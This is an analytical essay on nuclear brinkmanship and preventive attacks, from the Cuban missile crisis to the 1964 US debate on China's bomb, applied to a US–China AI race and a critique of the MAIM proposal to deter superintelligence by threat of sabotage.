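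Besides the missiles that could reach American cities, Soviet troops in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for use in battle. Washington had seen some launchers for short-range rockets but did not know that the warheads were on the island, which was the most serious gap in its knowledge. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned of them only at a conference in Havana in 1992. Moscow had told its commander not to use them without permission, but the warheads had no electronic locks to stop him.

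Kennedy's military chiefs were urging air strikes and an invasion of Cuba within days. Kennedy had threatened full retaliation for nuclear missiles fired from Cuba at other countries, but nobody had said what would follow if Soviet troops used a nuclear weapon on an American landing force. The invasion could have set off a nuclear war, and the Americans who would have ordered it did not know this.

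### Threats that leave something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling had already explained how a danger that nobody fully controls could be useful. "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), starts from a weakness in nuclear deterrence. If carrying out a threat would destroy the country that made it, an opponent has good reason to think it is a bluff.

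Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, in which a state does something that makes nuclear war more likely instead of threatening to start one on purpose. For example, it can send ships to confront an enemy, which exposes both sides to accidents, misunderstandings and the decisions of frightened officers. The enemy can believe in that risk even if it is sure that no sane leader would choose war. Schelling compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper, on which a climber may slip at any point. If two climbers are tied together, each can frighten the other by moving down the slope, even though neither would jump.

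The quarantine could not remove any missiles from Cuba, but it brought the two navies together and raised the chance of a fight that neither leader wanted. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) quotes Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war was "between one in three and even", and finds it sobering that a leader would start a confrontation at those odds.

The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that the chance in Schelling's theory works through people, who differ in their tolerance for risk and their ability to control their emotions. If Orlov's account of B-59 is right, the risk that day depended on which officers were aboard.

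### Powell's model of brinkmanship

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into a formal model. In his version of 1988, two states bargain in turn, and neither is sure of the other's resolve. Resolve here means the greatest risk of war that a state will accept to avoid giving way:

(value of winning − value of giving way) / (value of winning − value of war)

Suppose a challenger wants to take something from a defender. The challenger gains 10 if it wins and nothing if it gives way. The defender loses nothing if it keeps what it has and 40 if it gives way. Each loses 990 if there is a war. With these invented numbers, the challenger has a resolve of 1% and the defender has a resolve of about 4%. The table shows each side's expected payoff from standing firm, assuming the other gives way unless war comes first.

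| Risk of war | Challenger stands firm | Defender stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | −4.95 |
| 3% | −20 | −29.7 |
| 10% | −90 | −99 |
| 100% | −990 | −990 |
| *Result of giving way* | *0* | *−40* |

The challenger won't believe a threat of certain war, because the defender would rather lose 40 by backing down than 990 in a war. A 0.5% risk of war is believable but too small to deter the challenger. At 3%, the challenger would rather give way, while the defender would still rather stand firm. Any risk between about 1% and 4% therefore deters the challenger, even though neither side knows whether or when war would start.

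If both knew these numbers, the challenger would never begin. Crises happen in the model because each side may think the other is bluffing. A challenger might plan to press on for one more step and then withdraw if the defender hasn't given way. It will take that step if it thinks the defender is more than 75% likely to give way. If it is wrong, both sides face a 3% chance of a war that neither wants. Khrushchev made this kind of mistake when he gambled on secrecy and a quick American climbdown.

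In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell added a choice about how much force to use. More force raises a challenger's chance of prevailing but also the risk of nuclear escalation. Powell found that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. When extra force raises the nuclear risk more sharply, large conflicts become rarer and small ones more common. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* also models states fighting a conventional war that could turn nuclear by accident, which is roughly what an invasion of Cuba would have been.

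The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue in *Standoffs* that nuclear weapons are poor tools for forcing others to give something up. By their reasoning, America's conventional forces around Cuba and the deal over Turkey may explain Khrushchev's retreat better than fear of nuclear war does. The two explanations are hard to separate because he faced all of these pressures at once. But both leaders visibly became more careful as the risk rose, which is the part of Schelling's argument that matters most for deterrence.

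Brinkmanship restrains people only if giving way makes them safer. Khrushchev could turn his ships around, and the danger fell within days. Suppose instead that the challenger in the example faces the same 3% risk of disaster whether it presses on or gives way. Pressing on is still worth −20, but giving way is now worth −29.7, so the challenger presses on. This is the cancellation effect in Tan's model of the AI race. An unclear conflict trigger could therefore restrain Washington and Beijing as Schelling described, because a state that stopped provoking its rival would be less likely to end up at war. An unclear catastrophe threshold would not restrain either state in this way if the other carried on regardless.

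### The costs of a vague line

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015), a doctoral thesis that uses Cuba as one of its cases, is less reassuring about uncertainty. In a fait accompli, a state takes something and leaves its opponent to accept the loss or start a fight. Altman finds that since 1918 states have won territory this way far more often than by threatening another state into handing it over. Two thirds of these land grabs targeted a grey area, such as an unclear stretch of border or an island between two countries.

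That share doesn't account for the grey areas nobody touched, and land is easier to define than an AI capability. But the reasoning also applies beyond land. A state that can gain something without clearly crossing a line has less to fear from the threat meant to enforce it. It can also move in steps too small to provoke a response, which the lecture notes *Credible Commitments* call salami tactics. In Cuba, secrecy weakened the threat. Everyone understood what a ground-to-ground missile was, but the Americans had no proof of the missiles until a month after the first ones arrived.

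Altman and Schelling describe different kinds of uncertainty, and both can be right. In Schelling's account, the opponent knows which act is dangerous but not whether it will end in war. In Altman's, the opponent doesn't know, or can pretend not to know, which act the threat covers. A government that is vague about the consequences can choose its response when the time comes, as Kennedy did with the U-2. Being vague about the forbidden act is much riskier, because the other side may keep going until it crosses the line by accident. A demand that China or the United States must not get "too far ahead" in AI would be vague about the forbidden act.

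India and Pakistan show both effects in a nuclear rivalry. In 1999 Pakistani troops secretly crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied Indian positions near Kargil. India attacked them as soon as it found them but kept its forces on its own side of the line. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* cites this episode to argue that Altman's theory relies too much on states being reluctant to use force. When India sent soldiers across the line in 2016, it kept the raid well below the scale that might have led Pakistan to use tactical nuclear weapons. Pakistan has threatened to use such weapons first, but nobody outside its leadership knows exactly when it would. The threat seems to have kept Indian attacks small, though it did not prevent them.

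A clearer red line would not have solved everything in Cuba either. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) complains that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to draw a red line, and that Cold War debates paid too little attention to what the Soviets wanted. In 1962 Khrushchev wanted, among other things, to keep Castro in power. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba partly met that aim, which no threat could have done.

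### The alarms of 1983

Leaders during the Cuban missile crisis at least knew they faced a crisis. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an attack when tension was high but there was no open confrontation. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Satellites seemed to have detected one American missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors.

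Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. Ground radar showed nothing, he distrusted the new satellites, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But he could question it because he had a good idea of what a real attack would look like.

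Six weeks later, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its commanders practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet intelligence officers were already looking for signs of a surprise attack. During the exercise, the Soviet military put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe, noticed unusual activity and chose not to raise the alert level of his own forces.

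Historians disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. In 1990 a US presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger", and Nate Jones, who edited a collection of documents on the exercise, also treats the war scare as real. Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles doubt it. Miles argues that Soviet leaders knew they were watching an exercise and did not expect an attack. The aircraft alerts are good evidence that some commanders were taking precautions, but much weaker evidence of what the leadership in Moscow believed. Able Archer is therefore a weaker example of near-disaster than Petrov's false alarm, though Perroots could not have known this at the time.

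### What survival proves

The fact that Cuba and 1983 ended without nuclear war is only weak evidence that the standoff was fairly safe. Five crises that each had a one-in-five chance of ending in nuclear war would all pass peacefully about a third of the time. If Kennedy's lower estimate of the risk in Cuba was right, even that crisis was more likely to end in peace than in war. Someone who initially thought the risk in Cuba was equally likely to be one in three or one in 100 should still give the higher figure a 40% chance after learning that there was no war. The historical record may also be biased toward peaceful outcomes, because a nuclear war might have left few historians to study it.

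There may also have been fewer close calls than these accounts suggest. Orlov may have exaggerated, and several safeguards may have stood between each mistake and a war. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) proposes judging each crisis by how strong the reasons were to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders could control escalation. Control looks poor in the Cuban crisis, since officers shot down a plane and may have readied a torpedo without orders from Moscow. The strength of the reasons to strike first is less clear, because the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory. Those missiles made an American first strike very dangerous, but Moscow could not be sure that its forces would survive one.

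Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed about missiles in Cuba and misjudged each other's limits, but neither doubted that a large nuclear attack would be a catastrophe, or that he would recognise one. They could therefore treat every unclear step as a move towards a known danger, and turn back before reaching it. After the crisis, the two governments set up a direct line between their capitals to make turning back easier.

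Neither Washington nor Beijing knows where AI's threshold for catastrophe lies, so they have no comparably clear danger to turn back from. Someone in Petrov's position could not dismiss a warning by comparing it with a real loss of control, because nobody has seen one on a catastrophic scale.

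## The American debate over attacking China's first bomb

While Kennedy was trying to avoid war with the Soviet Union, he was also looking for ways to stop China from getting the bomb. Between 1961 and 1964 American officials discussed sabotage, commando raids and air strikes against China's nuclear facilities, and they asked Moscow whether it would help. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson decided to let China test its bomb. By then the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, considered the test inevitable, according to *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964), a note by the director of the CIA. The debate is the closest precedent for a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme, because American officials had to decide what to do about a secret project they could only partly see.

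### Kennedy looks for a partner

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces through declassified documents how far Kennedy was willing to go to prevent it. In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a test ban treaty with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. His envoy Averell Harriman wrote to him that Washington and Moscow could together make China stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

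In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to pressure China, from propaganda and a naval blockade to air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called open military force unrealistic. He expected China to retaliate and the conflict to grow if the United States acted alone, but thought China might quickly give in if the Soviets cooperated with the United States.

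Soviet leaders were not interested. In May McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, suggested private talks to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who deflected the suggestion. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reports that the State Department's published record left out a passage from the diary of Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission. The passage, from his account of a White House meeting on 21 June about the test ban talks, concerns an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. In July Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev replied that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, and that countries without them shouted the loudest.

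Kennedy then turned to Taiwan, whose government still hoped to reconquer the mainland. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids on the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba, but the two governments agreed to study the idea. In December the Joint Chiefs produced a plan for a conventional air attack. It required so many flights that they also suggested studying a nuclear attack.

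### Arguments for and against an attack

Kennedy had called a nuclear China intolerable before anyone had studied in detail what it would change. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, finished such a study in October 1963. He concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not alter the balance of military power in Asia. American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, so a Chinese leader who used the bomb first would invite the destruction of his own country. Johnson expected Beijing to gain some political influence over its neighbours, but he thought Washington could offset this by promising to defend them.

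Robert Johnson then examined the attack itself in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (1964). The United States had identified two main production sites, at Baotou and Lanzhou, but could not be sure there were no others. If bombers missed one, China might still test a weapon, and Washington would have to explain a half-finished attack. Even a successful attack would disable the sites for only four or five years. China could rebuild them with stronger defences, and the United States would have to decide whether to attack again. To do lasting damage, it would have to destroy research laboratories, which aerial photographs could not identify, and probably kill the scientists.

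China might also retaliate against Taiwan, which would force Washington either to widen the war or to let down an ally. The political case for an attack was also weak. The United States was telling Asian governments that a Chinese bomb would matter little, so it could hardly use that bomb to justify an attack. Robert Johnson considered sabotage the least objectionable option politically. A team of 100 men dropped from the air might overpower the guards at one site and disable key equipment before being killed. But people would assume that Washington had approved any raid from Taiwan, so the United States would find it hard to deny responsibility.

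Henry Rowen of the Defense Department made the strongest case for an attack at a lunch of government planners in September 1964, and a White House aide, Robert Komer, summarised it in a memorandum to Bundy. Rowen agreed that China would have little nuclear capability for years and would not suddenly become more aggressive. But he worried about the next 15 years, because the Soviet Union had become enormously powerful within 15 years of its first test. He thought China could have crude intercontinental missiles by then, and India might build a bomb much sooner. He argued that a limited, non-nuclear air attack would set China's program back two to five years and might discourage China from rebuilding. If the attack was secret, he thought, Beijing might even prefer to say nothing about it.

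Robert Johnson replied that China was much further behind than the Soviet Union had been in 1949. He accepted that the best reason to attack was the danger that other countries would follow China, but he thought that some, such as Israel, would want the bomb anyway. His superior, Walt Rostow, argued that the Soviet Union had become more cautious once it had nuclear weapons. Rostow and Komer also feared that an attack would set a precedent, for instance by encouraging Egypt to attack Israel's nuclear facilities. Rowen cheerfully agreed when others objected that he had combined the best case for an attack with the worst case for Chinese behaviour.

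Rowen was right about the missiles. China tested an intercontinental missile over its full range in 1980, less than 16 years after its first bomb. But it did not threaten its neighbours with its weapons in the way Kennedy had feared, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. Nobody can know what would have happened, but I think they are right, because an attack would have risked war from the first day for a benefit that would have lasted only a few years.

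### The decision of September 1964

Two days before that lunch, on 15 September, Rusk, Bundy, the CIA director John McCone and the defence secretary Robert McNamara decided that they preferred a Chinese test to an unprovoked American attack. They would consider striking the nuclear sites only if the two countries were already fighting, and they wanted to approach Moscow once more. President Johnson agreed the same day. When Bundy raised the matter with Dobrynin on 25 September, the ambassador indicated that Moscow already took a Chinese bomb for granted.

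It is uncertain how much Robert Johnson's work influenced the president. Rusk had sent him a short summary in the spring, but there is no sign that he read the studies. The president was also anxious to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and he was seven weeks from an election, running as the peace candidate. Bundy was harder to persuade. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, though Burr and Richelson think he may only have meant further study.

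China could not have known what would provoke an attack, because Washington did not decide until a month before the test. In the autumn of 1963 the columnist Stewart Alsop told readers that Kennedy's inner circle agreed in principle to stop a Chinese bomb by any means, but the government never announced a red line. In early September 1964 William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, suggested that Rusk hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China prepare its defences and give it a justification for the bomb.

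### What the CIA saw and what it missed

The United States had photographed China from satellites since 1960, and Taiwanese pilots had flown U-2s over the mainland since 1961. The best American satellite cameras could distinguish objects less than half a metre apart. In the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (26 August 1964), American intelligence agencies used this evidence to judge whether China would soon test a bomb. The table compares their judgments with what historians have since learned.

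| | American estimate, 26 August 1964 | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Test site at Lop Nur | Ready in about two months | China tested a bomb there 51 days later |
| Date of the first test | Probably after the end of 1964 | 16 October 1964 |
| Material for the bomb | Plutonium, with too little available | Highly enriched uranium |
| Baotou | A plutonium reactor, probably working since early 1964 | A plant for nuclear fuel components, with no such reactor |
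| Lanzhou | An unfinished plant, behind schedule | A plant that had made bomb-grade uranium since January |

The analysts could see the test site and judged it correctly, but they had to infer the bomb material and got it wrong. They expected plutonium because the other nuclear powers had used it in their first tests, and because a bomb needs less plutonium than uranium. The Lanzhou plant also looked too small to enrich uranium to weapons grade. The analysts admitted that it would be odd for China to finish a test site before a bomb was nearly ready, but they attributed this to uneven progress. Workers at Jiuquan had assembled the first test device, including its nuclear core, a week earlier.

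Some people judged China's progress more accurately. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that China would have put up a test tower unless it was planning a test. He also took seriously a report that China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October. Two scientific advisers told the CIA that it was wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium. Taiwan's intelligence services had thought that the Lanzhou plant was working as early as 1963, but Washington seems to have ignored them.

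On 15 October CIA scientists withdrew the August estimate and warned that a test could come at any time, and would come within six to eight months. China carried out the test the next day. On 17 October McCone still told the president's advisers that Lanzhou would not work for another two or three years, and said China had obtained enough plutonium from two reactors. Three days later Seaborg reported that radioactive debris from the explosion contained uranium.

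An attack in September would therefore probably have come too late to prevent the test. Bombing Lanzhou would have slowed the production of further weapons, but the material for the first had already left the plant. A commando raid on Baotou would have found no reactor to destroy. An attack in 1963 could have done much more damage, but Washington knew even less about the programme then. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) said that July that analysts could not judge the programme's present state with any great confidence.

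### Later attacks in Iraq and Iran

Other governments have since chosen to attack. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq then built up a larger, more secret effort to enrich uranium. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

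In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its leading nuclear scientists. The United States joined the attack and dropped heavy bombs on three sites, including an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. Trump said the attack had obliterated them. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that Iran's nuclear program had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. International inspectors could no longer verify where Iran kept more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. American intelligence was far better than in 1964, but the attackers still faced the two problems Robert Johnson had raised, missing material and a temporary delay.

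Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, but it could not destroy Israel or the United States. States have been more cautious toward nuclear powers. During border fighting in 1969, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities but did not attack them. China already had some nuclear weapons by then.

### How the precedent applies to AI

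China's test was public and unmistakable. Eleven American monitoring stations detected its electromagnetic pulse, aircraft collected debris, and Beijing announced it. But anyone who wanted to prevent a Chinese bomb had to act before the test, on evidence about factories, and that evidence misled the CIA. Even a completed advance in AI might not produce a public event, a problem discussed in a later section.

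The nuclear sites were also few and could not move. AI data centres are large and hard to hide too, but a company can copy a finished model to computers elsewhere, and its researchers can work in another building. Attacking data centres might therefore slow future training but leave the most dangerous system intact, much as attacking Lanzhou would have left China with its first bomb.

The arguments against an attack in 1964 are weakest when applied to superintelligence. Robert Johnson called a Chinese bomb tolerable because the United States would still have far more weapons and could deter China from using its own. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals would have no such protection. Delay would also matter more. The United States already had the bomb in 1964, so an attack could only have postponed China's. In an AI race, if China is seven months behind,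 sabotage that delayed American developers by a year would put China five months ahead.

But Kennedy's fears are a reason to be careful with this argument. He also expected a rival's breakthrough to upset the world, and officials were planning raids before anyone had examined whether he was right. *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, which the arms control official George Rathjens wrote after the test, disputed the calmer view, arguing that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. Governments have even less evidence about what superintelligence would do, so they could overestimate its effects, as Kennedy did with China's bomb, or underestimate them.

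Retaliation would be much more dangerous now than in 1964, when American officials hesitated even though China could do little more than hit Taiwan or nearby American bases. Today China has several hundred nuclear weapons and missiles that can reach American cities. That makes an open attack on either country's AI programme much less attractive than the raids on Iraq and Iran, and deniable sabotage more tempting.

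A government planning such sabotage would also have the same reason for silence that Robert Johnson gave in 1964. Announcing a clear red line might persuade a rival to stop, but it would also reveal what the rival needs to protect. A state that doubts its threat will work may therefore prefer to keep secret what would trigger a conflict, and the rival then cannot know how close it is to an attack.

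## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals will sabotage any state that comes close to building superintelligence alone, and that fear of this will stop states from trying. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In 1964, by contrast, American officials decided that they could tolerate a Chinese nuclear bomb. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, when the paper was published.

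A penalty on whoever races alone can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but no court can impose one on the United States or China. If MAIM worked, each country would impose the penalty on the other by threatening sabotage. Nobody would need to know exactly where the catastrophe threshold lies, provided the threat applied well before it.

### How the standoff would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether the rival loses control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keeps control and may then dominate everyone else. They think a government afraid of losing the race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control. Arthur Compton, by contrast, set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million. Other countries would share the danger from AI without having agreed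 to it.

The proposal lists responses from mild to severe. The mildest is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as spoiling a model's training, and then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Next are physical attacks on the same targets, which the proposal describes as probably unnecessary. The most severe response is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

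A state could try to protect its data centres by building them deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage, and a rival could strike before construction was finished.

To keep the standoff from turning into a war, the two sides would explain in advance how their responses might escalate, so that neither mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger attack. They would also improve their cyberattacks to avoid needing missiles, build data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from smugglers and reckless regimes. Inspections would help each side tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might carry out these inspections and protect a site's secrets by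 reporting only whether it was obeying the rules.

The least intuitive measure is to leave AI projects exposed to sabotage on purpose. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding not to fortify large data centres. They would protect AI models against well-funded terrorists, but not against the best government hackers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this target is narrow, because security has to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists and weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects.

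The comparison with the nuclear standoff has a serious flaw. Mutual assured destruction left cities exposed but many of the weapons safe, so a threatened government could risk waiting. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the exposed target is the project that might bring victory. This gives a fearful rival an incentive to attack first, preferably before the project is finished or well protected.

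In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja acknowledge that nuclear deterrence works through retaliation, while MAIM works by disrupting a project before it succeeds. But they argue that MAIM should be judged on the facts about AI, and that it only has to hold for some years, until states can build a system that is easier to verify.

### Prediction and recommendation

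Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will behave this way and recommend that states help keep the standoff stable. They deny calling for attacks on anyone. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, complain that the prediction and the recommendation are hard to tell apart.

The paper's summary claims that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whereas its appendix suggests only that such a standoff may soon exist. The summary's claim is hard to accept. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves quote Amodei and Altman on AI systems that speed up AI research, and believe that most leading developers plan to fully automate this research. Companies that expected foreign governments to sabotage such a project would have good reason to say less about it. The threat may become real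 only when a project is closer to success, but in that case it does not restrain anyone yet.

Someone can accept MAIM as a prediction and still reject it as a recommendation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney writes that people who favour MAIM should want remote data centres, imperfect cybersecurity and a China that worries more about superintelligence, while those who would rather see the United States win should want fortified data centres, training spread over many places and a firm promise to punish sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think this second approach is not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without agreed rules.

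The choice depends partly on how hard superintelligence is to control. Even a forced slowdown may be worth considerable risk if superintelligence can be made safe only after a long pause, but not if attacks on data centres would probably lead to nuclear war.

### Whether China would expect to lose everything

Sabotaging a nuclear power makes sense only if a government expects something terrible to happen otherwise. Delaney therefore starts by asking whether China would expect to be disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. He counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party falls from power or China is no longer a great power. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will come to expect this.

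The size of the American lead matters more than who finishes first. An American superintelligence that arrived one week before a Chinese one would probably change little. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that the gap would be large, because China was only about six months behind and could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the first country to automate AI research fully might pull far ahead before anyone could catch up. Delaney added that even a stolen model might not close the gap if China had too little computing power to use it as effectively as the United States.

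China would also have to recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones, and note that governments spy on their rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. Delaney mostly agrees, but thinks it is much easier to find out what an American system can do than to predict how it will change the balance of power. He also believes influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans about whether language models can lead to superintelligence. China could therefore have good intelligence about American progress and still recognise the danger too late.

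A more fundamental objection is that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser of the race. Delaney thinks even an ingenious attack on an enemy's missiles would probably leave some working, potentially with dozens of warheads. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence altogether, for instance through much better missile defences. No one can rule this out, but an attacker would have to trust an untested system with the survival of its own cities, which is the difficulty James Fearon raised.

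But a country can lose a great deal without losing a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overcome nuclear weapons, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state overpower its rivals in any lesser conflict. China's nuclear missiles might protect Beijing but not China's position in a dispute over Taiwan. The risk of losing such a dispute would be a reason for sabotage, though a weaker one than the survival of the state, and it would justify a cyberattack more easily than a missile strike.

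China therefore has less reason to sabotage an American superintelligence if its nuclear weapons would still protect it against one. Otherwise, it has a strong reason to act early, while its missiles can still discourage American retaliation.

Even a dominant United States might leave China alone. The losses from overthrowing its government could outweigh the benefits, especially if a few Chinese missiles survived. But Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would bind Washington once nobody could challenge it. He mentions the possibility of designing American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that safeguard, but he suspects Washington would be reluctant to limit itself that much.

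### Stopping a project or delaying it

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, which the next section covers. The other four are that the threatening state can act, that it is willing to, that the penalty outweighs the gain from defying the threat, and that the other side weighs harms and benefits when it decides.

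There is already doubt that sabotage could stop an AI project. Developers monitor a model's training closely, so they may notice sabotage, and they can often return to an earlier version. AI hardware is also spread over many sites with different owners. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI concludes that sabotage would slow a project but not end it.

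States can deter by denial or by punishment. Denial persuades an opponent that its plan will fail, while punishment threatens to make it suffer even if the plan succeeds. MIRI notes that threats of denial tend to be less likely to escalate, and MAIM relies mainly on them. If sabotage can only delay superintelligence, states would also have to punish by attacking things unrelated to the project, which would increase the danger of war.

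Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also argued that a state threatened with sabotage has little to lose by continuing its AI programme, because it would lose about as much by halting the programme as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply.

A small calculation shows how serious this problem is. Suppose a state spends *I* on a bid for superintelligence. Success is worth *V* more than mutual restraint, after allowing for the risk of losing control. Let *m* be the chance that sabotage defeats the bid, either by ending the project or by delaying it until the rival catches up, and let *F* be any further punishment for a state whose bid fails. A winner escapes that punishment because nobody can challenge it. The threat deters the bid if

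*m* > (*V* − *I*) / (*V* + *F*)

The table shows how reliable sabotage has to be when the bid costs 10.

| Further punishment | Prize worth 100 | Prize worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 45% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 49.5% |

If a state faces no punishment beyond the sabotage itself, sabotage has to be almost certain to work to deter it, and even more certain when the prize is bigger. Adding punishment lowers the required odds a good deal, but the state threatening it has to risk a much bigger conflict. A cautious government might give up at lower odds of successful sabotage, because failure would waste an enormous investment. MIRI accepts that such caution could help MAIM, but warns that leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake may take risks they would normally avoid.

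Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop anyone. A state that expects sabotage has to spend time and money on protection, which slows its research. If the threat applies mainly to the most dangerous methods, the state may choose safer ones. If it carries on and refuses inspections, its rivals will at least know what it intends. They also argue that supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

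Delay may achieve more than the critics allow, since a year's delay would more than erase the American lead. Delaney points out that China could also claim to have tampered with American models. Even if the claim were false, American generals might no longer trust those models in weapons or military planning. If they dared not use a superintelligence, it would give the United States no decisive strategic advantage.

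But the United States could delay China's projects too. Root first models the race as a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that a slowdown on both sides would be welcome, since each country in a race tries to slow only its rival. If sabotage delayed both equally, the gap would stay the same. The extra time would make the world safer only if researchers used it to learn how to control superintelligence, which they could do more easily in a cooperative pause than in projects under constant attack.

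### Attribution

Many cyberattacks are hard to trace, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods. Nuclear deterrence would be much weaker if nobody knew who had fired the missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution, because a state that expects someone to wreck its project is deterred regardless of who that is.

They are right about denial, but attribution still matters for keeping the peace. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't compete in building its own. If Russia did so, the United States might blame China and retaliate against it.

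Secrecy also conflicts with using sabotage as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that early, limited attacks can show a rival that it has gone too far. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some kinds of sabotage partly because a victim may mistake them for ordinary faults. Sabotage works as a warning only if the victim recognises it, and a victim that recognises it may retaliate.

Deterrence also requires assuring governments that they will be safe if they comply, and this assurance weakens as more countries become able to carry out sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues say a project is at risk if any rival considers it too dangerous. The United States could therefore keep every promise it had made to China and still suffer sabotage from Russia.

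### Retaliation by a nuclear power

If China attacked an American AI project and Washington knew it, the United States could respond with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer the possibility of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case the threat to sabotage American AI would not be credible.

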